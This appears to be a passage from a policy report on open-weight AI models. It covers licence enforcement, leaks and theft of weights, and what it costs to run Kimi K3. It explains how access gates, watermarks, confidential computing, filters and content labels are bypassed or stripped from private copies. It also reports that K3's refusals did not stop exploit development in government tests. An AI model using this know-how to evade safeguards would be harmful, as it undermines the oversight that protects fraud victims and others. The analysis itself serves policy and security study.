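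The second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked at models with the simplest licences. It traced chains from a dataset through a model to a GitHub application, and kept those in which all three were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another short permissive licence). It searched the files of the 4,077 models in these chains for the full licence text, counting a match of at least 90%, and found it for only 171. The other 95.8% had a label but lacked the text that the licence requires people to pass on. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

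Large companies did no better. The researchers checked 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations on Hugging Face, and only seven had both the text and the notice. The search may have missed some files with unusual names, but it found 93.6% of the relevant material in a test, so any missed files would not change the result much.

These figures are even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than the 2025 audit's, because none of these licences restricts use. Where text is missing, the publisher has usually left it out, and the people most at risk are honest users who cannot prove what they are allowed to do. The audit also does not show whether developers of models with use restrictions attach their terms more carefully.

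Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text a model may revert to ordinary copyright, so that only its author may use it. This assumes that copyright covers the weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right that it probably doesn't, a missing licence exposes users to much less risk. Jewitt and colleagues also point out that courts have enforced open-source licences, but those cases concerned software that people wrote.

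RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* describes a scan of about 2.9 million models, almost 70% of which had no licence. RedMonk adds that some models trained using Llama now have an Apache label, although their makers could not give away rights that Meta had kept. A user who relies on that label may break Meta's restrictions without seeing them.

### What winning a case would achieve

If MiniMax identified a gang that had used its M3 model for fraud, and a court accepted its claim, MiniMax could ask for damages. It would struggle to show a loss, because M3 is free for small users and the money was taken from the fraud victims, who are not parties to the licence. The court could order the gang to stop using the model, and MiniMax could end the gang's licence, but the gang's copy of the model would still run, and people who already risk prison for fraud are unlikely to obey an order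 about a licence.

Damages are easier to estimate for commercial breaches. If a large host ignored the Kimi K3 licence, Moonshot could cite the host's income from the model and the fees other hosts pay.

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over a breach of its terms. Developers had only suspended accounts on their own services. Henderson and Lemley thought image generators offered perfect test cases, because Stable Diffusion's licences forbid harassment and exploitation and many people had used the model to make sexual images of others without consent. No developer appears to have brought such a case since.

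The most comparable lawsuit is about licensed data. *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, describes a dispute over broad limits on how a customer may use such data, including bans on commercial and competitive use. If the case reaches judgment, it may show how a court interprets such broad terms, but it would not decide whether anyone owns a model's weights.

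Henderson and Lemley think the lack of lawsuits has more to do with legal uncertainty than with cost. Some of the developers are among the richest companies in the world and could pay for a lawsuit. A developer that lost would show everyone that its terms were weak. Winning could also cause problems, because AI companies train on material from websites whose terms increasingly forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened such terms would help those websites sue them. Developers also have more reason to sue competitors than criminals.

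### What enforcement can do

Developers can ask platforms to remove copies without going to court. Platforms usually cooperate because US law protects them from copyright claims over their users' uploads if they promptly remove material when the owner complains. Meta sent takedown notices after its first Llama model leaked in 2023 but, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. Such notices also depend on a copyright claim that may be invalid, though a platform can remove a model under its own rules whether or not the weights are copyrighted.

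Companies with assets may obey a licence that a court might not enforce, because a lawsuit would be expensive even if they won. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not uphold. When the legal right is clear, as it can be with open-source software, courts can award damages. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL, a licence that requires people who share modified software to share the source code too.

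This pressure can deter the wrong people. The licence for Llama 3.2 forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. That might lead a careful academic to drop a study of how easily the safeguards come off, but it would not stop a criminal from removing them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, so that enforcement does not depend on a developer's rights or its willingness to sue.

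Public authorities can act against some misuse without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unlawful business practices, so the city did not need to prove that anyone owned the weights or had accepted a licence. It did need to be able to find the defendants.

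### The Cobalt Strike comparison

The closest comparison from ordinary software is Cobalt Strike, a program that imitates an attacker so that security teams can find weaknesses in their own networks. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to customers it has vetted, but criminals cracked older versions by removing the protection that stops unlicensed copies from running. Anyone could then get a copy through illegal marketplaces.

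In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft estimates that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

In 2023 Fortra began a campaign with Microsoft and Health-ISAC against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, its security-testing tool. Health-ISAC shares information about security threats among health organisations. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* described both legal and technical action, and warned at the outset that the work would need persistence. The partners built an automated system that identifies the copies and sends takedown notices to the companies hosting them. Law enforcement agencies have also acted against abuse of the tool, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

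According to Fortra, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike fell by 80% in the two years to March 2025. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* and other outlets' reports all take the figure from the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* says the figure refers to copies "observed in the wild", and Digitpatrox adds that Fortra was counting the copies it saw each day. Digitpatrox also reports that the partners seized more than 200 malicious web domains.

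The figure therefore covers only copies that Fortra could detect in use, not files that criminals had stored or hidden. Some attackers may also have switched to other tools, so attacks may not have fallen by the same amount. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) also claims that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States is now less than a week, and credits the automated notices. Despite these limits, the campaign is good evidence that an owner can make stolen software harder to use after losing control of it.

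Fortra had several advantages that the developer of an open-weight model would lack. It had a clear copyright in software that people wrote, and it could treat every cracked copy as illegal. A gang's copy of M3 may be identical to one that a hospital uses with permission, and only the gang's use of it breaks the licence. Cobalt Strike is also easier to detect. Health-ISAC's *Cobalt Strike takedown effort cuts cracked versions by 80%* (2025) explains that attackers use it to communicate with the computers they have broken into, so investigators can look for that network traffic. A model can draft phishing emails on a private machine without producing any.

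The method should transfer better to public services that run on open models. A website that sells fake nudes has to be visible to its customers, and it usually depends on a hosting company that can shut it down. The owner can start again with another host, as many users of Cobalt Strike presumably did, so someone would have to keep sending notices.

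## How weights leave the developer's control

A developer can publish a model's weights, give them to approved applicants, install them on a customer's machines, or lose them to a leak or theft. What the developer checks beforehand depends on the route, but in each case anyone who controls a machine that holds the weights can usually copy them.

### Public and gated downloads

A public download involves no check. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4-Pro from Hugging Face, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek learns who they are.

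Gated downloads can involve very little screening. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the default for a group of gated models is automatic approval, which admits any user who agrees to share their contact information with the developer. Developers who want to check each applicant have to turn on manual review. Otherwise, they get a list of names and addresses, some of which may be false.

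Even a minimal restriction on downloading weights has some legal use. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of models, release the weights under Apache 2.0, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a gated download that records each person's agreement to an acceptable use policy. If one of them used the model for fraud, the record would help to show that they had agreed not to. However, Apache 2.0 also lets them pass the model on to other people, who will not have agreed to the policy.

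Meta has checked its applicants more closely. According to its *Hugging Face* guide, people who want a Llama model must enter their information and accept the licence, after which a review can take up to a few days. People who applied for Llama 3 through Meta's own website received a download link by email. The link expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, although anyone could request another. Downloaded files kept working after the link expired.

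These reviews turn some people away, and not always consistently. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user describes being refused on Hugging Face after Meta's site had supplied the model. Another user replied that Meta's employees make these decisions by hand and that Hugging Face is not involved. In *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, a developer at a US university reports that they could not get access through either site and received emails about Llama 2, an older model.

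Meta has also refused applicants for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, one applicant claimed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and planned to study robotic manipulation. An engineer at a Shanghai robotics company made a similar appeal in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application* and guessed that the first form had been incomplete. Neither appeal mentions Meta giving a reason, so they do not show whether it was screening for dangerous users or for badly completed forms.

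Gated models make up only a small share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, those that required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads in 2025, and those that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%. These figures understate the use of gated models, because a copy that someone else uploads without the gate counts as an ungated model.

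### How an ungated copy defeats the gate

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and required people to request access. The file history of Nous Research's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* shows that this developer group uploaded its own copy of the smaller version, which has 8 billion weights, on the same day. The copy's page had no request form, so people could download it without applying to Meta. It was still online in August 2026 and had been downloaded 251,431 times in the previous month. That figure is not a count of people, since Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software repeatedly downloads old models without putting them to any real use.

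Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, also uploaded Llama 3. In *is this the llama-3-8b model clone?*, a user asked whether the upload was a copy, and Unsloth replied that it was, "But no gated access". Another user compared digital fingerprints of the two sets of files and found that they differed. Unsloth explained that it had adjusted how the model handled two tokens, and then replaced its version with an unaltered one. A careful user can compare fingerprints to confirm that an unofficial copy matches the original, so a gang can avoid Meta's form and still get the same model.

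Someone on the forum also told the applicant from the US university about this workaround, suggesting they try Unsloth or use a Mistral or Qwen model instead.

One approved person can also give a group access to gated model files. In *Llama 3.1 models*, volunteers who convert models into smaller formats discuss how to obtain Meta's gated files. One member who already had approval shared that access with another, and the team began producing converted versions. Meta had reviewed one applicant, but everyone who used the volunteers' work got converted files.

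The people who made these copies did not necessarily break Meta's licence. The Llama licences allow users to redistribute the models if they pass on the terms, and Nous Research included the Llama 3 licence with its upload. Meta used a form to control who could get the model from it, but the licence let anyone who got the model that way offer it to the public.

Many users now get their models from such intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. A person who gets a model this way may never see the developer's page. The gate still affects people who stop at the first refusal. They probably include some casual wrongdoers, but they also include honest researchers who don't like to use an unofficial copy.

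### AlphaFold 3: a licence with a real access check

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind, which developed it with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, released the code and weights for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone can download the code from GitHub, but people have to ask Google for the weights.

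The terms close the gap in the Llama licences. Only people at non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes and government bodies, may use the weights, and only if they received them directly from Google. They may share the weights within their organisation but not outside it. Someone who finds a copy elsewhere therefore may not use it, even for academic research.

Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights asks for the applicant's name, organisational email address, Google account and country of residence, and for the name, country and website of their organisation. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two to three business days. It can use the website to confirm that the organisation exists, and the email address is some evidence that the applicant works there.

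Boston University describes the procedure in a guide for its researchers. It warns staff whose university email does not run on Google that the request will fail if they enter that address as their Google account. The university's computing staff cannot intervene if Google rejects someone. Although the terms allow sharing within an organisation, the university tells each user of its computing cluster to request a personal copy and to answer "No" to the form's question about giving other researchers access.

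Google also puts a unique identifier in each file and may keep the applicant's details and download records for an extended period to investigate violations. If a copy appeared online, Google could use the identifier to trace it to the person who requested it, probably an academic with a job and a reputation to protect. An approved Llama user who reposted the files took no comparable risk.

An identifier does not stop anyone from copying the AlphaFold 3 weights, a single file of about one gigabyte that fits on a memory stick. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can get round watermarks in weights with some effort, but considers them useful in the same way as fingerprints in a criminal investigation. Google's control depends on its choice of recipients and on their fear of being identified, and could fail if one of them were careless or had their computer hacked.

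Google still controls the weights this way but has relaxed its terms for the code. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page on GitHub listed the code's licence as Apache 2.0, though the request form still describes it as non-commercial. Scientists who don't want to apply for the weights can use the hosted AlphaFold Server, which is also for non-commercial work and handles a narrower range of molecules.

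AlphaFold's terms look designed mainly to protect a business, since they ban work for companies and the use of the model's predictions to train a similar one. They limit access for everyone else as a side effect. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome, a model that interprets DNA, also restrict it to non-commercial use but let users share the weights under certain conditions, according to the copy in AboutCode's licence catalogue. The label "non-commercial" therefore does not show which of the two models Google was trying to contain.

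### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta's first LLaMA model was an earlier attempt to combine a restrictive licence with an access check. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Vice quotes Meta as saying that it chose a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta said it would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta said on its *LLaMA* page that they would receive download links once approved.

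The check kept the package restricted for a week, until someone posted a BitTorrent link to all of it on the anonymous message board 4chan on Friday 3 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how the link spread and how someone asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add it to the download instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed takedown requests, which it eventually gave up on.

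A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thought the result was worse than either full openness or full control, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". This seems right about the first weeks, when an honest researcher would still have waited for Meta's decision while a criminal could use the torrent.

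The person who posted the link was anonymous. Since Meta sent the files only to approved applicants, the source was presumably one of them, or someone with access to one of their computers. An applicant would have accepted the licence, so Meta could have sued them for breach of contract if it had been able to identify them. The thousands of people who then downloaded the torrent had not accepted the licence.

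Even if a developer gives its weights only to very reliable applicants, a leak becomes likely once it approves enough of them. Suppose each approved applicant independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights. With 1,000 applicants, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 5,000, it is less than 1%.

CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. In March 2026, a copy of the smallest version was still on Hugging Face as huggyllama's *llama-7b*, and had been downloaded 193,615 times in the previous month. The uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has approved them and they have lost their own copy or had trouble converting it, but nobody checks whether they meet these conditions.

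Meta responded by making later models easier to get. From Llama 2 onwards it allowed commercial use, except by very large companies. It kept the request forms, but people could easily avoid them by using ungated copies. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as Meta's first model without open weights. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that in October Meta published the weights of a new model, Muse Spark Open, three days after announcing two closed ones. The 2023 leak matters little in practice now, because criminals can download far more capable models that are openly available.

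### The Mistral leak of 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unfamiliar model named miqu-1-70b, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He wrote that it was an old model Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers.

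The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a file's source but did not prevent the upload. Mistral does not appear to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the model. Mensch instead edited the page for *miqu-1-70b* with the comment "Might consider attribution".

The leaked files were still on miqudev's page in May 2025, and other people had built new models from them. The maker of one, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, warns users that it is based on "a leaked asset" and has no licence. Its page showed only five downloads in a month when last recorded in August 2026. The hosting company Featherless lists another derivative, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024), for creative writing. This model combines the leaked model with another one, and Featherless's customers can use it without downloading anything.

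Mistral had far fewer recipients to watch than Meta, and it had a business relationship with them. The customer whose employee leaked the model had reasons to keep it private, but the employee either did not share those reasons or did not think about them.

### Closed models on a customer's machines

When a developer installs a closed model on a customer's own servers, the contract will normally forbid copying. This contract has more force than a public licence because the developer knows who the customer is, the customer has agreed to the terms, and both sides expect to go on doing business. However, as the Mistral leak showed, it does not physically stop the customer's employees from copying the weights.

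Ordinary encryption protects only the stored file of weights. The computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using processors that keep part of their memory unreadable even to the administrator.

The customer receives the weights in encrypted form. The processor starts the approved software inside protected memory and produces a signed report of what is running there. The developer's server checks the signature and the report, and sends the decryption key only if both are correct. The weights are then decrypted inside the protected memory, so the customer can use the model without seeing them. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, using NVIDIA chips that support confidential computing.

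The protection is weakest against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that their TEE.fail attack could extract secret keys from protected server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They could then forge the signed reports, which would let an attacker get a developer's server to send a decryption key to an unprotected machine. Chip makers generally do not promise that their processors will withstand physical attacks like this. A customer that runs a model on its own servers has the time and physical access needed to carry one out.

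Confidential computing offers good protection against a curious employee or a remote hacker, but much less against a hostile customer with a laboratory. Weights are harder still to protect at a site without an internet connection, because the developer cannot check the machine from a distance or stop sending it keys. For a customer with such a site, the developer relies mainly on the contract and its judgement of the customer.

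### A file released through a hosted service

Weights can also get out through a product feature. Meta offered an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 only through its own API, which let some customers fine-tune the model and download the result. In *Llama 3.3 8B Instruct*, a user describes gaining access to this feature in December 2025, downloading a fine-tuned copy and recovering from it what they believe to be the original model. They then published the recovered model on Hugging Face, where it had 4,252 downloads in a month.

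The user did not hack anything, and probably did not breach the terms either. They quote Meta's API terms, which put a downloaded model under the ordinary Llama 3.3 licence, and conclude that they may redistribute it. Meta lost little, because the model was small and it had already published larger ones. A developer of a more dangerous model would need to check each new feature for this kind of opening, since an ordinary customer could find it without intending to steal anything.

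### Theft

If a hacker steals the weights of Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic cannot sue for breach of a licence, because the hacker never accepted one. It would have to rely on criminal law, trade secret law, or copyright, which may not protect weights. The law against breaking into computers is more useful here than it is for open-weight models, because the hacker has entered a system without permission. But the hacker may be an officer of a foreign intelligence service who will never appear in court.

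RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They are defined by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies |
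| 5 | Operations to which the most capable of those agencies give top priority |

The scale is useful because how secure a company is depends on who is attacking it. A company at level 3 might keep out fraud gangs but still lose its weights to a determined state. RAND recommended that developers keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer employees access to them, use confidential computing and prepare for insider threats.

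RAND also suggested physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This protects large models better because they take longer to copy. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes and would take about two weeks to send over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, which would give a developer monitoring the connection time to notice. The AlphaFold 3 file would take about 13 minutes at the same speed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced limits of this kind among other new security measures. Such limits would do little against an employee who could carry away a disk, so they have to be combined with physical security and rules that require two people to approve access.

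A theft could also go unnoticed, so a lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. A thief who wants to use a model rather than sell it has no reason to publish the file, and the stolen copy never contacts the developer's servers. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the people responsible posted the files in public.

### Slowing the spread of a copy

A developer cannot recall a model once it has been published, leaked or stolen. Taking down the original does not reliably help. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that modified models persisted in copies across separate accounts and sites, whatever happened to the first upload.

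The developer can still affect how quickly copies spread. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows the spread, and suggests offering a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. This works on users who want a good model, but a gang that chose the old version for its lack of safeguards would keep it. Replacement also did not usefully reduce the danger from LLaMA, because the models that made it obsolete were more capable and just as easy to download.

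NTIA points out that people are more likely to run large and heavily used models in commercial data centres, where a company can act on a legal request. A takedown campaign might therefore have more effect on a copy of K3 than on a small model that runs on a laptop.

Developers cannot take back weights once they release them, so they have to decide carefully beforehand. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model further only when they have evidence that its risks are under control. They acknowledge that there is no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The UK AI Security Institute recommends releasing in stages and watching for harm at each one. Meta's first stage for LLaMA gave outside researchers the complete weights, which leaked to the public a week later.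 A developer that starts with hosted access can stop the release at any point before it shares the weights.

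## What it takes to run a downloaded model, and which safeguards survive

Model weights are useful only with a computer that can run them. Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and most people would then be unable to run it. A small model can be running on a laptop within minutes. Size therefore largely determines who can run a private copy and who has to buy access from a host. This matters for misuse because a private copy lacks most of the safeguards that a developer or host puts around a service.

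### The arithmetic for Kimi K3

A language model generates one token at a time, and the computer needs the model's weights for each token. To run at a useful speed, the computer keeps the weights in the fast memory of an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic and usually a graphics chip (GPU). If the weights are too big for one accelerator, the operator has to spread them over several.

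K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, the format many developers use. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits. If all of them were at 4 bits, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, but Moonshot kept some parts at 16 bits. This brings the average to about 4.5 bits per weight, according to Runpod's *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod*. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, calculated a total file size of 1,560.94 gigabytes.

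Dividing that total by 80 gigabytes, the memory of an NVIDIA H100, gives 19.5, so the weights alone need 20 of these accelerators. The newer B200 has 192 gigabytes, which gives 8.1, so the operator needs nine.

Real installations are larger because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and operators usually buy or rent these accelerators in machines of eight. The last column below comes from the installation guide for SGLang, free software for running large models.

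| Accelerator | Memory on each | Number that can hold the weights | Number in a working set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

K3 can "barely fit" even on a machine with eight B300s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, another free program for running models. Runpod's recipe for the same hardware limits the model to 128,000 tokens at a time, an eighth of what Moonshot designed it to handle.

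According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot itself recommends far more hardware for K3, a "supernode" of 64 or more accelerators, and has not published a minimum. A host with thousands of customers might need that many, but a single user does not.

Few individuals could buy any of this hardware, but they can rent it. In July 2026, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 GPUs for $64 an hour, or $2 per GPU. This was "spot" capacity, which is cheaper because the company can take it back at short notice. Five hours would cost $320 and a month of continuous use about $46,000. At the same rate, Moonshot's 64 accelerators would cost about $92,000 a month. Buying the chips is a much higher barrier, which Solaiman and colleagues estimated at $256,000 for an earlier DeepSeek model.

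The software for running downloaded models is free and improving quickly. One such program, vLLM, supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, with ready-made packages for several types of hardware. On 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, vLLM ran K3 at 118 tokens a second for one user, or 370 with a small helper model that guessed the next few tokens. Someone who can manage a rented server could probably get K3 working without knowing how Moonshot built it.

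An operator may also be able to run K3 more cheaply, but more slowly, by keeping most of its weights in ordinary server memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, and Moonshot AI states that it uses only 104 billion of its weights, about 4%, for any one token. The parts in use change from token to token, so all of them must remain accessible. The long waits would not suit a business, but they might be acceptable to someone with a single question.

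### Who can run what

Small models need much less memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. That fits on a well-equipped laptop, as Alibaba says. K3's files are about 115 times larger. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a fairly cheap computer.

A casual user can therefore run a private copy of a small model but not of K3. A criminal group can run small models on its own computers and rent computers to run K3 for short periods. A large company or a state can install K3 permanently.

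Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint framework from Concordia AI and Zhipu. They argue that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors because the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain. This is right about casual users but less reassuring about criminals, since a group that makes its living from fraud can afford a few hundred dollars. Zhipu also has a commercial interest in the argument because it releases large open-weight models.

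A model's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A gang that wants phishing emails has little reason to rent a cluster, because a model on a laptop can write them. Hacking takes more skill, but the largest model is not always the best at it. On Moonshot's own hacking test, V4.1-Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line, beat Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Hardware costs therefore stop most people from running K3, but not from running a model with comparable hacking skills.

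### Hosts and the commercial clause

Most people who use a model as large as K3 get it from a host. Analysts cited in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* expect few customers to run K3 themselves because of the computing costs. Webster and Xu report that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush after K3's launch, and they think it almost certainly needs other hosts to meet demand.

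This strengthens the clause in the K3 licence that requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services. Reuters's sources described the talks as early and said the two sides had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had announced its own in July.

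Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, on 18 September. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet, in *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026), reported this as the start of the revenue-sharing arrangement with Moonshot, but gave no percentage. It also reported that Alibaba's cloud had reached a similar arrangement.

The outcome at Microsoft is less clear. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft's customers could use K3 by 30 July, three days after the weights came out and almost a month before Reuters reported the talks. They used it through Fireworks, a smaller host whose models Microsoft offers on its AI platform, Foundry. On 5 November Microsoft (2026) announced that K3.1 Pro was coming to Foundry, and five days later it announced a version run by Fireworks. These announcements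 suggest that the companies came to terms but do not establish what Microsoft pays. Google does not appear to have announced an agreement.

The clause has probably brought Moonshot money that a permissive licence would not have. It has done little to restrict access to K3, because Moonshot wants the big cloud providers to sell it. A buyer in good standing can now get the model from more places than in July.

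### What a host can add

A host controls the servers, so it can restore some of the protection that the developer gave up by releasing the weights. It can check who its customers are, and monitor or refuse their requests, as a developer does on its own service. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend measures for organisations that run open-weight models, including filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and on the number of requests, and human oversight. Operators can update these controls quickly when attackers find a new trick, whereas retraining a model takes time and people then have to choose to install the new version.

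Hosts that want to stop customers from using K3 for hacking need their own controls, because the model's refusals are weak in at least this area. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3's hacking abilities. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 did worse because it was less skilled, not because it refused.

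Some of the controls that clouds advertise protect customers but do not by themselves catch customers who misuse a model. Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3* reports that K3 on Bedrock comes with the same access controls, encryption and auditing as Bedrock's other models. A bank can use these to limit which of its employees use K3 and to keep data private. To catch misuse, the cloud company has to watch its customers and be willing to lose some of them.

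The public K3 licence doesn't require hosts to do this. Moonshot could add safety conditions to its private agreements with hosts, but like Zhipu's security review, these wouldn't cover small hosts, which need no agreement and may have nobody looking for misuse.

### Going round the hosts

A misuser who finds a model host too careful can instead rent a bare machine and install any software on it. Runpod's guide shows K3 running on a single rented machine with eight B300 accelerators. The customer signs up with Runpod and downloads K3 from Hugging Face, without going through a model host.

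The rental company can still switch off the machine. It also knows how the customer paid, and the police can ask it for records. But it does not normally monitor what customers do on their machines, and many customers would leave if it did. A server running K3 for a fraud gang looks much like one running it for a translation company. The rental company has little reason to suspect anything unless a victim or an investigator traces an attack back to the server.

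K3's commercial clause may make renting bare machines slightly more attractive to everyone. A host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue has to recover that cost from customers, while a company that rents hardware and uses K3 internally owes Moonshot nothing.

The other option is a less scrupulous host. Anyone with the weights and enough accelerators can sell access to K3 without Moonshot's agreement, and a host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue runs little risk. Some hosts openly offer models of doubtful legal status, such as Featherless, which lists a model built partly from the weights that leaked from Mistral's customer in 2024. A host that ignores the licence might still filter out criminal requests, but if it chose to sell an unfiltered or altered K3, Moonshot would have no technical way to stop it.

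Big hosts stop many casual misusers and make misuse less convenient for criminals, because renting hardware takes more money and skill than opening an account, and each extra step leaves some record. They offer no protection against anyone who can run a model at home.

### Safeguards that stay with the service

A developer's filters do not come with the weights, because a filter is usually a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. Account checks and usage limits are likewise part of the website or API.

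Moonshot's published results show how much difference such controls make. The company compared K3 with American models on 80 programming tasks, some involving cybersecurity, and noted how often the other companies' safeguards intervened. Claude Fable 5 passed 13 tasks to a fallback model and refused one. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard intervened in 10. Moonshot listed no such interventions for K3.

A developer can publish its filter alongside the weights, and an honest business may want to use it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such tools valuable but point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The user can run the model without the filter.

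The same is true of labels on AI-generated content. A hosted image generator can mark every picture it produces so that others can recognise it as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues warn that someone with a private copy can skip this step and remove any label the developer has tried to build into the weights. Disinformation and fake nudes made on a private machine are therefore harder to identify.

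Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge open releases more strictly than hosted ones. A developer that runs a service can accept a model with somewhat more dangerous abilities because its filters and account checks will reduce the risk. If it publishes the weights, it has to assume that some users will run the model without them. DeepSeek followed the same reasoning when it decided to test candidates for release with their filters off.

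### Refusals trained into the weights

A model downloaded from its official page still has its trained refusals. Before release, the developer usually trains it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it declines similar requests by itself.

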